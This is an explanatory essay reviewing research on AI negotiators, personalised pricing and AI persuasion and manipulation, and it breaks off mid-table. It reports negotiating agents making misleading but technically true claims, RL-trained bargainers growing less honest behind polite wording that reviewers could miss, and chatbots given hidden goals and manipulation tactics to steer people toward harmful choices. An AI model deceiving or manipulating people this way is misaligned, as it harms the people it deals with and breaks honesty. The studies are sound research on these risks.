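Suppose a year of service costs the phone company €100 to provide. Each customer has a reservation price (the most they would pay), which is equally likely to be anywhere from €100 to €200. The company names one price, and the customer takes it or leaves it. At a price of p, a share (200 − p)/100 of customers buy, so the company's average gain per customer is:

(p − 100) × (200 − p) / 100

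The company's average profit per customer is highest at a price of €150. Half of the customers buy and the company makes €50 on each, which averages €25 over all customers. Those who buy would have paid €175 on average, so their average gain is €25, or €12.50 across all customers.

Now suppose that software tells the company something about each customer's reservation price before it names a price:

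| What the company knows | Prices it charges | Company's average gain | Customers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual | €150 | €25 | €12.50 |
| Whether it is above or below €150 | €150 or €125 | €31.25 | €15.63 |
| Which quarter of the range it is in | €112.50, €125, €150 or €175 | €39.06 | €10.16 |
| The exact figure | The customer's reservation price | €50 | €0 |

If the company knows only which half of the range a customer is in, nobody is worse off. Customers above €150 still pay €150, and some who couldn't afford that now buy at €125. If the company can sort customers into four groups, those in the top group pay €175, and customers as a whole lose more from this than they save from the lower prices at the bottom. A company that knows exactly how much each customer would pay sells to everyone and keeps the entire gain.

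The company wouldn't necessarily choose the prediction that helps its customers. If it could ask only one yes-or-no question about each customer, the most profitable would be whether they would pay about €167. Asking it would bring in €33.33 per customer and leave customers with €11.11 each, less than they get when the company knows nothing about them.

The customer in this example can't reply, but a real customer can protect herself by bargaining, misleading the company or going to a rival. Rules on personalised pricing may also protect her.

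### Working out what someone would pay

People seldom reveal their reservation price, so a negotiator has to infer it from how they respond. Suppose the company asks for €160 and the customer refuses. If she refuses only prices above her limit, the company can rule out limits from €160 to €200, and the best price to try next is €130.

But a customer who would pay €180 might also refuse €160 in the hope of a better offer. Suppose that 40% of customers could afford €160 and three in ten of them bluff in this way. These bluffers make up 12% of all customers, and the 60% whose limit really is lower also refuse, so one refusal in six is a bluff. Once customers learn that refusing brings the price down to €130, more of them will bluff, so the company's inferences become less reliable the more openly it acts on them.

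In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a program that reasons from refusals in this way. In their game, three players trade coloured chips. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. If a player won't swap a blue chip for a green one, the program rules out values below 50 cents for that player's blue chips. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, allowing for the chance that nobody accepts.

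Groups of three such programs achieved 74% to 80% of the greatest possible gains from trade, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour version, groups of people achieved 59% and groups of GPT-4o agents 62%. Every group contained only one kind of player, and the program may be better at interpreting copies of itself than people, who refuse trades for many reasons.

An AI can also learn from how fast the other side concedes. Suppose a seller's asking price falls from €200 to €180 and then to €164. If the seller closes the same fraction of the distance to its limit each time, the fraction must be a fifth and the limit €100, because a fifth of €100 is €20 and a fifth of the remaining €80 is €16. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bargainer that concedes in roughly this way, with some random variation. It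 concedes faster or slower depending on its urgency to reach a deal and on whether its stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. In some versions of the test, the tone of its messages reflects this stance, so an AI negotiator can learn from the wording as well as the prices.

A seller can also get buyers to sort themselves by how much they are willing to pay. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five language models negotiate with one another 15,000 times over goods from Craigslist and Amazon. When selling, the most successful model opened far above its cost and lowered its price gradually. It got the largest share of the gains and made the most deals. The buyers who did worst conceded quickly, which showed the seller what they were willing to pay.

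Bergemann and colleagues call this a form of price discrimination, because buyers pay different prices depending on how hard they resist. The seller doesn't need a profile of the buyer beforehand. People seem to bargain similarly. The researchers cite a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

### Good guesses and ordinary deals

Language models can be very good at predicting an opponent. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had language models play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs that played in patterns, such as choosing whatever beats the opponent's previous move. The strongest models won more often than 411 people who had played the same programs, and an analysis that modelled their play suggests that they tracked their opponents in more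 detail than the people did.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who expects rock only has to play paper, but a car dealer who knows that a buyer wants a long warranty still has to decide what to ask for in return. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps AI buyers and sellers, who bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each side had private priorities. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one side a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

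Sellers who received the list didn't benefit from it. The table shows each side's average result on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal contract.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 |

The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain is too large for that. The informed sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for much in return. Their written reasoning identified the buyer's priorities, often early on, so they had understood the list. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. When the researchers made the agents state before every offer what they would give up and what they wanted in exchange,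 the deals got no more efficient and informed agents reached fewer of them.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between understanding an opponent and using that understanding across 13 models, each of which played 1,800 negotiations against the simulated bargainer. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, capturing 69% of the available gain. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate picture of its opponent but captured only 60%. All 13 models did 1 to 6 percentage points worse when the wording of the messages contained useful clues. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models conceding too much to a friendly opponent and reacting badly to a pushy one. The leading models' estimates of their opponent also did not improve over ten rounds of offers.

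Exact knowledge of the opponent helped the stronger models. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.7 the opponent's true limit, urgency and stance, it did better than a reference program that had to work these out and then calculated its best moves. When they gave it only the correct probabilities, it closed just 1% of the gap between its usual performance and the reference program's. The model therefore seems to struggle to act under uncertainty. That is a serious limitation with real people, because forecasts about individuals are uncertain and often vague.

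These experiments used models from 2024 to early 2026, mostly without special training in bargaining. Cosentino and colleagues suggest that training on whole negotiations, instead of single replies, might close the gap. Reinforcement learning over whole games did produce a profitable strategy in the trust game.

### Honesty and credulity

Negotiators can also try to shape what the other side believes. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots*, had pairs of agents haggle over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. In some negotiations, one agent knew both reservation prices while the other knew only a possible range for its opponent's. Another language model then rated the informed agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest).

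The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, scoring 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale where 2 means evaluating claims critically. In a related test where neither side knew the other's limit, a seller played by Claude Opus 4.7 stated a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

Yet agents didn't gain by misleading the other side or by knowing more. In all five models, the uninformed party got most of the gain, although game theory predicts that the informed party should. When two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 bargained and only the seller knew both prices, the buyer got 70% of the gain, compared with 52% when both knew them. The uninformed agents tended to open with demanding offers, and the informed agents made concessions towards them. Cosentino and colleagues found the same effect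 of the opening price.

The results changed when Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with its own profit as the reward. Training only the buyer moved prices in the buyer's favour by 45% of the total gain, and training only the seller moved them the other way by 35% to 47%. In one case, buyers on average paid more than the goods were worth to them. The trained agents' honesty scores also fell, although honesty was not part of the reward. In an example from a model trained to play both sides, the messages stayed as polite and bland as before while the offers became more extreme, so someone who reviewed only the wording might miss the change.

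Weaker models can also agree to terms outside their own limits. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI buyers and suppliers. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, mid-level models did so 0.6% of the time, and the best models never did. A simple program that checks each contract for a loss before the agent signs it would prevent this.

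People have exploited AI sellers too. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked an AI shopkeeper in their newsroom into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

### Emotional tactics

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) instructed AI buyers and sellers to act neutral, angry, afraid, sad, surprised or happy while they bargained over 350 products. The agents displayed assigned emotions rather than reading anyone's feelings. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was deliberately set below the seller's cost, so an ideal pair would agree about 50% of the time.

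Happy buyers made a deal 28.9% of the time, neutral ones 15.3% and angry ones 0.4%. Angry buyers got sellers to drop their prices quickly but then almost always walked away. Fearful buyers got larger discounts than happy ones (17% against 10%) but reached a deal only 3.5% of the time. If a failed negotiation counts as no discount, happy buyers averaged a discount of roughly 3% and fearful buyers about 0.6%. The experiment used older models. Most of its instructions told the agents how to behave as well as what to feel, although naming only the emotion gave consistent results.

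*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a much larger competition, in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then negotiated with one another. According to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), entrants came from more than 40 countries and their agents held over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did well here too, consistently beating cold ones. An agent instructed to win by ruthless tactics did badly because other agents kept walking away.

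Therapist 2.0, one of the strongest entries, was instructed to build rapport like a therapist, listen actively, and then use what it had learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. Its success comes closest to showing that a negotiator can benefit from insight into the other party. But the agent was also pleasant to deal with, and nobody ran it without the instruction to use what it learned, so the contest can't separate the effect of insight from the effect of friendliness.

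All the bargainers in both studies were AI agents, so the experiments largely did not test whether a chatbot that detects a human buyer's anxiety can use it to get a higher price. An AI's pretended anger might also work better or worse on a person than on a model that training has made agreeable.

### Project Deal

In a December 2025 test, Anthropic gave each of 69 employees $100 and a Claude agent to buy and sell for them in an office marketplace (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. The agents then posted listings and haggled without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

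All the agents in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market, in two of which each person had a 50% chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the same people were selling the same things in every copy, the researchers could compare the models directly. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given a median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller.

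The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, where 4 is perfectly balanced, and the people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Someone who sees only their own deal has little to compare it with, so a customer whose agent pays €5 too much for a phone contract would probably be just as satisfied as one whose agent gets the better price.

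Project Deal doesn't show that Opus's advantage came from modelling the other party. Anthropic didn't measure what the agents inferred about one another or run any agents that couldn't make such inferences. Opus might have guessed buyers' limits better, but it might also have asked for more or held out longer. When the two models sold the same lab-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60 and got $65 after several buyers competed for it, while Haiku asked for $40 and got $35. The opening price explains most of that difference.

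The agents did sometimes understand their own clients accurately. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had judged his taste correctly, but he probably wouldn't have bought a second one himself.

A stronger model isn't always the better bargainer, either. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the pattern of Project Deal held only among models from the same company. When the best models from different companies bargained, Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27% of the gain as a seller, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. The split depended most on how patient the researchers told each agent to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain. A company might therefore gain more by telling its agent to be patient than by buying a better one.

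In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once the researchers allowed for sellers' higher asking prices. The employees were also bargaining with colleagues, and companies might instruct their agents very differently. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that, before putting its own agents into such negotiations, Anthropic is consulting law firms about how to represent a client without crushing the other side.

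### Bargaining with people

The best-known AI to negotiate with people is Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make private agreements, which they are free to break, and then move at the same time. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes how Cicero inferred the other players' intentions from its conversations with them, planned its own moves around the ones it predicted they would make, and wrote messages to further its plan. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

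Cicero shows that a program can plan successfully around predictions of people, but not that it persuaded them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports 24 further games, of which Cicero won 20. Copies of Cicero filled every seat not taken by a human, about 59% of all seats, so average players in those seats would have won around 14 games. Human players could often tell which opponents were Cicero. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), citing a later analysis of the program, attributes its success mainly to strategy and much less to communication.

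In a newer experiment, *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026), pairs competed for 30 rounds over a prize worth 100 points. Some people played against another person, and others played against an AI trained on data from 206 human pairs. Both players came out ahead in 14.9% of the human pairs but only 5.1% of the pairs with an AI. Only 28 of the 206 training pairs had done this, too few for the AI to learn how. A model that learns from what people usually do can therefore fail to learn a rare kind of cooperation that would help both sides.

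People also treat an opponent differently when they think it's an AI. In a November 2026 study, *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri had 2,234 Americans play in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, at least two players had to agree on how to divide 12 points, which were worth money. The screen described each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human, and nobody knew how they were described to the others.

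When players labelled human faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, their opening offers gave the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4. Over all rounds in the mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than players labelled human. They were left out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from getting a smaller share when they were included. The gap remained even in deals that all three players accepted.

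Some groups read that the AI was acting on behalf of a human. This made little difference: the gap was 15 pence per round, compared with 16 pence for an independent AI, although the study can't rule out a modest effect. People who send an AI to bargain for them may therefore get worse offers before it has said anything. If the loss is as large in real negotiations, the agent would have to make it up through better bargaining before its owner gained anything.

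## Does knowing the person make an AI more persuasive?

People often worry that a chatbot will work out someone's personality and weak points, then pick the argument most likely to persuade them. A similar worry arose before chatbots, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for using data on millions of Facebook users to target political advertising. Language models make such targeting cheaper because they can write a different message for every voter.

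Telling an AI about the person it is talking to has usually made it only slightly more persuasive. AI systems are very persuasive, and in typed conversations they now outperform human experts, but this seems to come mostly from supplying a lot of information quickly.

### AI against experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner who tried to change their view, and then rated the proposal again. The partner was either an AI or a person, and the researchers didn't say which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

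The best human persuaders in each expert group could win prizes of up to £1,000. One group was the top performers in a tournament among 1,154 online workers. Another was 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. The 19 professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved participants' views, compared with the control group.

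| Persuaders | Shift in views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have said in their place. The gain from coaching was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Across the first two experiments, no individual persuader's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

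The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers were typing to strangers, so the result may not hold on a doorstep, where a fundraiser's voice and presence could matter more.

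### Slowing the AI down

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. With those limits, the AI's lead disappeared and it did as well as the coached debaters.

The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how far they shifted people's views. Participants also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower out of 100 on both the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it, and about 7 points lower on making them feel understood.

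The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, to fewer than five. The restricted AI therefore made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them. The restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade better. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include the argument that a given person finds convincing. If this last reason is right, an AI that makes 37 claims needs to know less about the person, because it doesn't have to work out beforehand which claim will persuade them.

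### What personal information added

The best test of whether personal information makes an AI more persuasive is an earlier, larger study by an overlapping team, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The average conversation moved people's views by about 9 points out of 100, or 10.6 when the researchers told the AI to rely on facts and evidence.

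The researchers gave the AI personal information in three ways. They added the person's initial opinion, and the person's explanation of it, to the AI's instructions. They trained models on conversations labelled with such opinions and nine demographic and political facts. They also used the same information to help choose among possible replies. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than one point. Other changes did much more:

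| Change | Extra shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI personal information | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open models only) | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
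| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

Predicting how people generally respond made the AI more persuasive, while adding details about the individual made little difference. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to forecast how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one forecast to move the person most. This is a simple version of the method Dezfouli and colleagues used in their games, where one program searches for the action that a behavioural model favours. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model, but added well under a point to the leading commercial models.

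A gain of 0.43 points could still matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people, especially if the personal data cost nothing. But that is only about a twentieth of the total effect, so a campaign without personal data would be almost as persuasive.

AI can become less accurate when it is told to persuade with facts. About 81% of the AI's claims in the 2025 study were accurate, but when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue with information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because instructing a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. But in the 2026 contest with experts, participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Being able to inspect the AI's reasons protects people less when they have 37 claims to check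 in 15 minutes.

### When facts don't help

The advantage of factual arguments depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gave several models the same instruction to argue from facts, in two American experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. The instruction made no difference on average. In the first experiment, it helped Gemini 2.5 Flash a little but reduced the share of people GPT-4.1 won over from 17% to 13%.

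Facts also seem to matter less for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), AI models tried to get British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Telling the AI to inform people about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it was the worst of eight for getting signatures. The most successful strategy let the AI combine all the others, including appealing to emotion and helping people plan when and how they would act. It beat the worst strategy by only 7.5 points.

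The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with the petition and the behaviour of people who already supported it. Predicting who already agrees can therefore help a campaign even if tailoring arguments doesn't, because the campaign can send its chatbot to the people whose behaviour it is most likely to change. Similarly, a phone company could gain more from knowing which customers are wavering than from knowing what to say to each one.

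### Studies in which personalisation helped

Some experiments do suggest that personal information makes AI more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people briefly debate GPT-4 or another person online. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than in debates against a person without it. The same information did not make human opponents more persuasive.

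The 81% compares a personalised AI with a human, so it mixes the effect of the information with the effect of the AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information is a better test of the information's effect. The odds were 49% higher with it, which the paper originally reported as statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) fixed a calculation error, after which the difference was no longer significant (P = 0.07). The information could plausibly have slightly lowered the odds or more than doubled them, so the experiment was too small to settle the question.

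Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested social-media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 or human writers tailored some of the posts to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Tailored posts did better in one of the two experiments. In the other, posts tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse, so a wrong guess about the reader can make a post less persuasive. Participants had only 10 cents each to give away or keep.

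In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* by Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), ChatGPT wrote messages to fit psychological traits such as personality and moral values. The messages influenced people's attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health.

Other studies found no clear benefit. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar result for GPT-4 messages tailored to as many as nine personal attributes.

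Personalisation can make an AI less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether an imaginary city should follow its experts' advice on paying for flood barriers. GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. With some people it explained the arguments through their job, studies or hobbies, with some it added praise and emojis, and with some it did both. Either change alone made it less persuasive than the plain version. Both together worked better than either alone, but no better than the plain version. The plain version was already very effective. In all four groups, most of the people who had first accepted the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

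### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Yazan and colleagues describe political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which a chatbot tailored its answers to each person's political preferences. Analysis of the first three experiments suggested that personalisation was the chatbot's best strategy. The fourth experiment included a group that got untailored answers, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

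The kind of personal data probably matters too. Many of the studies used facts such as age and party, which barely improve forecasts of an individual's answers. People may also not care much about these traits. A 45-year-old nurse doesn't necessarily want arguments about flood barriers framed in terms of nursing. Yazan and colleagues cite an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring should work better with deeper traits such as personality and moral values, which fits the positive results with ChatGPT. But language models are weak at predicting how individuals differ, so they may often get those deeper traits wrong.

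Some studies ask people how persuasive a message is, while others measure whether it changed their minds. The two measures can give different results, since people may rate a message highly because it sounds like them and still keep their opinion. The age of the model seems less important. Some of the positive results come from older models, and a newer one may already be so persuasive that personal data adds less. But Caffier and colleagues found a benefit with GPT-4.5, which the large British study also used.

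Message length is another possible explanation. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and Caffier and colleagues limited posts to 280 characters. A persuader with room for only one argument has more to gain from knowing which one to choose. None of these studies varied both message length and personal data, so this remains a guess. If it is right, personalisation would matter more in text messages and advertisements than in long conversations.

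### Outside the laboratory

The researchers paid people to take part in these conversations. Simon argues that persuading people is the easy part and that getting their attention is much harder. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), the researchers tried to do both and worked out the price:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / chance that reaching them changes their view

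Researchers spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram ads inviting people to chat with a political chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Including the cost of running the chatbot, each conversation cost $3.68. In their earlier experiment, about 5 in 100 people still held the new view five weeks after a chat, which gives $3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74 per persuaded voter. Paying people to chat lowered the cost per persuaded voter to between $48 and $53. They estimated that it was $100 for ordinary video ads.

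This comparison depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that a chatbot works as well in the real world as in an experiment, while a video advertisement keeps only 1% of its experimental effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. At 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

Chatbots are also hard to use at scale because few people start a conversation. When the researchers offered $1 for a chat, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and only 73 wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes. Newer models may be more persuasive, but only with people who open the chat. In Chen, Kalla and Le's 2026 study, a chatbot raised support for a policy on college fees for immigrants by 20 percentage points,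 compared with 14 for a campaign video.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 British study, between 36% and 42% of the shift from talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the contest with experts, after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared when the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later. Repeated conversations might keep an opinion in place, but these experiments didn't test that.

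Participants in most of the experiments heard from only one persuader, but voters hear from both sides, and each side may have its own AI. Opponents can also attack the chatbot instead of its arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. People can still be influenced when they know an AI is trying to persuade them, as participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments were, according to Nature Asia (2025). Because those participants knew, it is hard to say how large the effect would be in a real campaign.

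### What could make personal knowledge matter more

The advantage AI has shown over human persuaders so far comes more from how much information it presents than from modeling the individual. That could change if AI systems had better information about people than their age and politics.

One way an AI can learn about a person is through measurements of their body. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 Turbo argued against the opinions of 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets, in replies of at most two sentences. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants learned this only halfway through the study. Until then, they rated the chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. Over the whole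 study, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 53% of the conversations with measurements and 26% of those without.

This doesn't yet show that the chatbot correctly inferred anyone's state. The version without measurements also lacked the instructions to infer a state and adapt to it, and it asked questions in 92% of its replies, compared with 68% for the version with measurements. Asking fewer questions and asserting more might make a chatbot more persuasive regardless of the person's heart rate. Giving the chatbot another person's heart rate, with the same instructions, would separate the two explanations.

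An AI can also get to know a person over a long relationship. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and some had neither. Repeated use, rather than personalisation, accounted for most of the change in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. But personalisation did change people's attitudes to sharing information and asking for advice. The chatbots weren't trying to persuade anyone, and the study lasted only five days.

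*MERIT* (2026) describes an agent designed to deal with the same person over several years. It keeps a record of past conversations, an estimate of how persuaded the person is, the arguments that worked or failed, and the concessions the person has made. It also stores reasons why an approach succeeded, so that it can reuse the approach later. Unlike a demographic profile, this record shows how one person responded to attempts to influence them. A phone company that has served a customer for ten years may already have much of this information in its call recordings, including the offers she refused and the one that persuaded her to stay.

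## Do AI systems exploit emotional and cognitive weaknesses?

A phone company that records what persuaded a customer to stay might also learn that she gives in when an agent makes her feel guilty. An agent who used this would be manipulating her. An AI system can come to manipulate people because someone instructs it to, or because its training rewards whatever wins approval or keeps people talking. Experiments have produced both kinds of manipulation, but most don't show the system finding an individual's weak point. The clearest case of a system picking out vulnerable people comes from training on simulated users.

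### Instructing a system to manipulate

Google DeepMind tested the first route in a study published in March 2026. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two invented food supplements. In the policy task, they rated a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. All participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then gave a final rating.

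About a third of participants learned more by turning over cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told half of these chatbots to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and told the other half not to deceive people or invent facts. The table shows how many of the people who began on the opposite side had switched by the end.

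| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On finance and public policy, the chatbot did much better than the cards, but telling it to manipulate people made no significant difference to how many participants switched. On health, only the chatbot told to manipulate beat the cards. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable, which may be because of its safety training on medical subjects.

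Some participants also risked money on their new views. In finance, 62% of those who had talked with the chatbot that was told to manipulate them risked part of a bonus on their investment plan, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. On the other two subjects, the chatbots did not significantly change how many people gave up part of their bonus.

For the policy conversations, another language model checked each reply for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot. The first chatbot's replies were manipulative more than three times as often, but it changed about the same number of minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of view, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. These are only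 correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, the results suggest that counting manipulative replies is a poor way to predict whether a system will change people's views.

Participants in India were more likely than those in other countries to commit money on health and policy topics, even though the conversations strengthened their views less.

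The study is better evidence that AI can influence people than that it can harm them. Neither fund was the wrong choice, and a chatbot that argues for one of them with true facts is partly using ordinary persuasion. King (2026) warns in DeepMind's summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The researchers also didn't test whether the chatbot adapted its tactics to a person's weaknesses, and they leave research on the personalised exploitation of vulnerable people to future work.

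### Pushing people towards a worse choice

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment in which 233 people discussed imaginary decisions with an adviser built on GPT-4o. The decisions involved either a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, or an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three harmful ones. One harmful product was cheap at first, but its subscription fees eventually exceeded the buyer's budget.

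One adviser tried to help. A second had a hidden goal that awarded 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Adviser | Purchases: to harmful | Purchases: to best | Emotional: to harmful | Emotional: to best |
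|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
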